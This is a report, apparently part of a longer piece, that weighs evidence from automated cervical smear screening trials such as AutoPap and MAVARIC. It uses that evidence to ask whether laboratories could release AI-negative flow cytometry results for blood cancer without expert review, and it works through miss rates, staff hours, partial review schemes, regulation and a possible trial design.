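In May 1998 the FDA approved AutoPap, a machine that scanned cervical smears and identified those most likely to contain abnormal cells. According to the approval record, reproduced in beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, AutoPap could mark up to 25% of slides as needing no further review, so those slides did not need a human reader. It also selected at least 15% of slides for a second human reading. The approval did not cover slides that the laboratory considered high-risk.

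The FDA reached this point in stages. In 1995 it approved AutoPap only for rechecking slides that people had already read. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reports that an FDA advisory panel opposed the wider use in 1996 and asked for prospective studies. The maker then tested AutoPap on more than 25,000 slides at five laboratories. According to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*, the machine reduced both false negatives and false positives compared with existing practice. The approval that followed still covered only conventional smears. Approval for newer, liquid-based slides came in 2001, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*.

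*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) describes a British trial that provided stronger independent evidence. People read the same slides as the machine, by then called FocalPoint, so the trial could show what would have been missed if slides had been released without review. The machine marked 4,569 of 20,882 slides (22%) for release. Those slides came from women who had 10 of the 321 detected lesions serious enough to treat, whereas a random 22% would have included about 70. Among routine screening samples, the machine would have missed 2 of 222 such lesions. These figures leave out any lesions that both the machine and the human readers missed.

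The trial also tested a more cautious use of automation, in which machines pointed out suspicious areas and people made the decision. This was 8% less sensitive than ordinary reading. Kitchener and colleagues found that most misses happened because people did not recognize abnormal cells the machine had shown them. Human review did not make this use safe, but releasing the lowest-risk fifth of slides without review would have missed very little.

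Britain's screening program later approved releasing results without review, according to LabMedica's *Automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples*. But the trial's miss rate applies only to patients like those in the trial. England now tests first for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, and examines cells mainly from women who carry it. These women are at higher risk, so a laboratory could not assume that skipping review would still be as safe.

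Genius, a newer AI system for cervical smears, still uses a human reader. According to Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm*, the software displays suspicious cells, and a person decides the diagnostic category, using a microscope if uncertain.

### Why flow cytometry is harder

| | Blood count | Cervical smear | Flow cytometry for blood cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
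| Who has the test | Patients of every kind | Mostly healthy women | Patients with suspected or treated cancer |
| Basis for release | Limits that anyone can read, plus analyzer warnings | The machine's ranking of each slide | A model's labels or score |
| Evidence | Each laboratory's own tests | More than 25,000 slides at five laboratories, then a large trial | Hundreds to a few thousand cases, mostly from single laboratories |
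| Next chance to find a miss | A smear or the next count | The next screening test | Other tests, if the physician orders them, or worsening disease |

The biggest difference between cervical screening and flow cytometry is how common disease is in the samples. A blood count with a blast warning leads to a smear, and a suspicious smear leads to flow cytometry, so flow cytometry is never done on many healthy people. About 1.5% of the slides that FocalPoint ranked came from women with a lesion that needed treatment, while more than half of the samples in Mayo's CLL service contained residual disease.

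The consequences of delay also differ. Most cervical lesions take years to become cancer, so the next screening test can often find a missed one in time, but acute leukemia can kill within weeks.

Five laboratories could test AutoPap together because they all used the same machine on the same kind of slide. Antibodies and dyes differ between flow cytometry laboratories, so evidence from one laboratory may not apply to another.

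### A thousand low-risk cases

Suppose a laboratory defines a low-risk group, such as patients with a slightly high lymphocyte count, no history of blood cancer and an unremarkable smear. It receives 1,000 of these cases, and 2% are truly abnormal. The AI has a sensitivity of 97%, so the expected number of missed cases is

1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.97) = 0.6.

The hours saved depend on how many cases the AI calls negative. If its specificity is 90%, it correctly calls 882 of the 980 normal cases negative. The laboratory then releases about 883 cases without expert review, including missed cancers. At Mayo's 4.2 minutes per review, this saves 62 hours, which works out to 103 hours for each missed cancer.

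The table keeps specificity and review time the same and varies the other two numbers. The sensitivities of 98.2% and 94.6% come from De Marchi and colleagues, who cite them for one model's detection of B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia and AML. The 69% is the sensitivity of ARUP's AML flag in routine use.

| Truly abnormal | Sensitivity | Missed per 1,000 cases | Hours saved | Hours saved per missed case |
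|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% | 0.15 | 63 | 418 |
| 2% | 98.2% | 0.36 | 62 | 172 |
| 2% | 97% | 0.6 | 62 | 103 |
| 2% | 94.6% | 1.1 | 62 | 57 |
| 2% | 69% | 6.2 | 62 | 10 |
| 10% | 97% | 3 | 57 | 19 |

Whether finding one missed cancer justifies 103 hours of review depends on what else the staff could do with that time. If their time costs $60 an hour and they catch everything the AI misses, review costs about $6,200 for each extra cancer found, which is modest for a blood cancer. The cost rises to about $25,000 at a prevalence of 0.5%, and doubles if reviewers catch only half of the misses. In the British trial, reading all the slides by hand was worth the cost only if the health service would pay £2,500 for each extra lesion found.

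The best argument for releasing low-risk cases without expert review is that experts might find more cancer by using the time elsewhere. In Mayo's CLL service, the 62 hours needed to review the low-risk group would also be enough for a second AI-assisted review of a year's negative results, of which perhaps 11 are wrong. Even if that second review found only three or four of the errors, it would help more patients than reviewing the low-risk group.

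The calculation assumes that the AI is equally good at detecting every disease. Suppose four of the 20 abnormal cases are CD5-negative lymphomas and the AI detects only half of them. It would then miss about 2.5 cases instead of 0.6. A laboratory therefore has to measure sensitivity directly in the low-risk group, because those patients may have a different mix of diseases from the patients in the validation study.

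A small pilot would not reliably show how often an AI misses abnormal cases. With 20 abnormal cases, an AI with 97% sensitivity has a 54% chance of missing none, and one with 90% sensitivity has a 12% chance.

### Partial steps

A laboratory can also reduce review without ending it.

Shorter review could save time, but the British trial suggests that faster reading can miss more. IBMS, the professional body for UK biomedical scientists, reports a model in which Genius cuts reading time from 12.9 minutes per slide to 4.0, with an estimated saving of about 71,000 staff hours a year in England. In the British trial, human readers also took a quick look at the slides that FocalPoint had marked for release. They flagged 26, none with a serious lesion, and missed all four of the most serious lesions. A quick review of cases the AI classifies as normal may therefore add little.

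A quick look can be more useful as an extra check. In *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, staff at a Montreal hospital spent 45 to 90 seconds on each routine smear before the full reading. This let the laboratory measure how many abnormal slides the full reading missed.

In technologist-only review, a technologist checks every file, but a hematopathologist sees only positive or referred cases. This is the easiest reduction in expert review to justify, because someone still opens each file and can notice an abnormal population that the AI labeled normal. A laboratory with good case records can count how often its hematopathologists change a technologist's negative result. If they almost never do, their time is better spent on other cases.

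In **delayed review**, the laboratory releases a preliminary result and checks it later. In Vancouver, oncologists needed a neutrophil count to decide whether to start chemotherapy. When a warning held up the full differential, the software released a preliminary neutrophil count about an hour before the full result. It did this 948 times over four months. Delayed review suits one number that a physician needs immediately, but it suits a negative MRD result poorly because stopping treatment can usually wait a day, and a physician who has acted on the preliminary result may not see the correction.

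A laboratory can review a fixed share of released cases at random, but this can miss errors. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a laboratory that rechecked one in 30 of its automatically released thyroid results during a trial run. Staff found no errors in the 151 results they checked, but the true error rate could still have been about 2%, or 90 of the 4,540 results released. Random review is even weaker when disease is rare. In the low-risk example, checking 10% of the released cases would take six hours per 1,000 cases and find one missed cancer in about every 17,000 cases. A laboratory would also need to plant test cases to learn whether the AI was failing.

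The next table sets out what each step would need in the United States.

| Step | Evidence needed | Legal change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter review | Reviewers catch as many planted cancers as before | None, once the director has validated and approved the new procedure |
| Technologist-only review | Hematopathologists almost never change a technologist's negative result | None under CLIA, but state law may require a physician if the report gives a diagnosis |
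| Delayed review | Later review rarely changes a result, and corrections arrive before anyone acts | None under CLIA if the written procedure allows it, but state rules on diagnosis still apply |
| Random review of a fixed share | The same as for full release, because most cases go unreviewed | The same as for full release |
| Full release of low-risk negatives | A large prospective study in the low-risk group | FDA authorization of commercial software for this use, and changes to state laws, such as Texas's, that require a practitioner to review AI records used in diagnosis |

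CLIA would not have to change to allow full release, since it leaves the review of flow cytometry results to the director. Its rules for cervical smears are stricter. Laboratories using automated screening devices must follow the manufacturer's instructions (CDC, 2012), so the limits in AutoPap's approval were binding. A director who released results from an in-house network would have to set and enforce similar limits alone.

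### What a first trial would need

No laboratory appears to have published a trial or routine use of releasing AI results without expert review in leukemia and lymphoma flow cytometry in 2025 or 2026, although an unpublished pilot could exist. Recent work on related tests is cautious. The Thai blood count study did not affect any patient's care. For bone marrow smears, *Assessment of the Performance of Siemens Scopio Digital Morphology* recommends using automated results as a first screen and leaving the final interpretation to people.

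A trial could start as a silent run, with the AI marking the cases it would release and staff still reviewing all of them without seeing the marks. A case should qualify only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The patient has no history of blood cancer, and the blood count and smear do not suggest one.
- No decision to start or stop treatment depends on the result.
- The file has enough good-quality events and no drift alert.
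- The AI finds no abnormal population, including any that falls below the usual reporting cutoff.

The laboratory should set the acceptable error rate before it starts. One wrong result in 500 releases would be close to FocalPoint's rate of one in 457 across all the slides it marked for release. If the laboratory found no more than two errors in about 3,150 qualifying cases, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate was below one in 500. Routine review could also miss some cancers, so a second reader or a molecular test should check a sample of the negatives.

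A laboratory with 1,000 low-risk cases a year would need more than three and a half years to collect that many. Several laboratories working together could finish sooner, but they would first have to agree on one antibody panel and show that the AI performs equally well on all their cytometers. If the trial succeeded, technologist-only review would be a sensible next step before full release, because a technologist could still catch a disease that never appeared in the trial.
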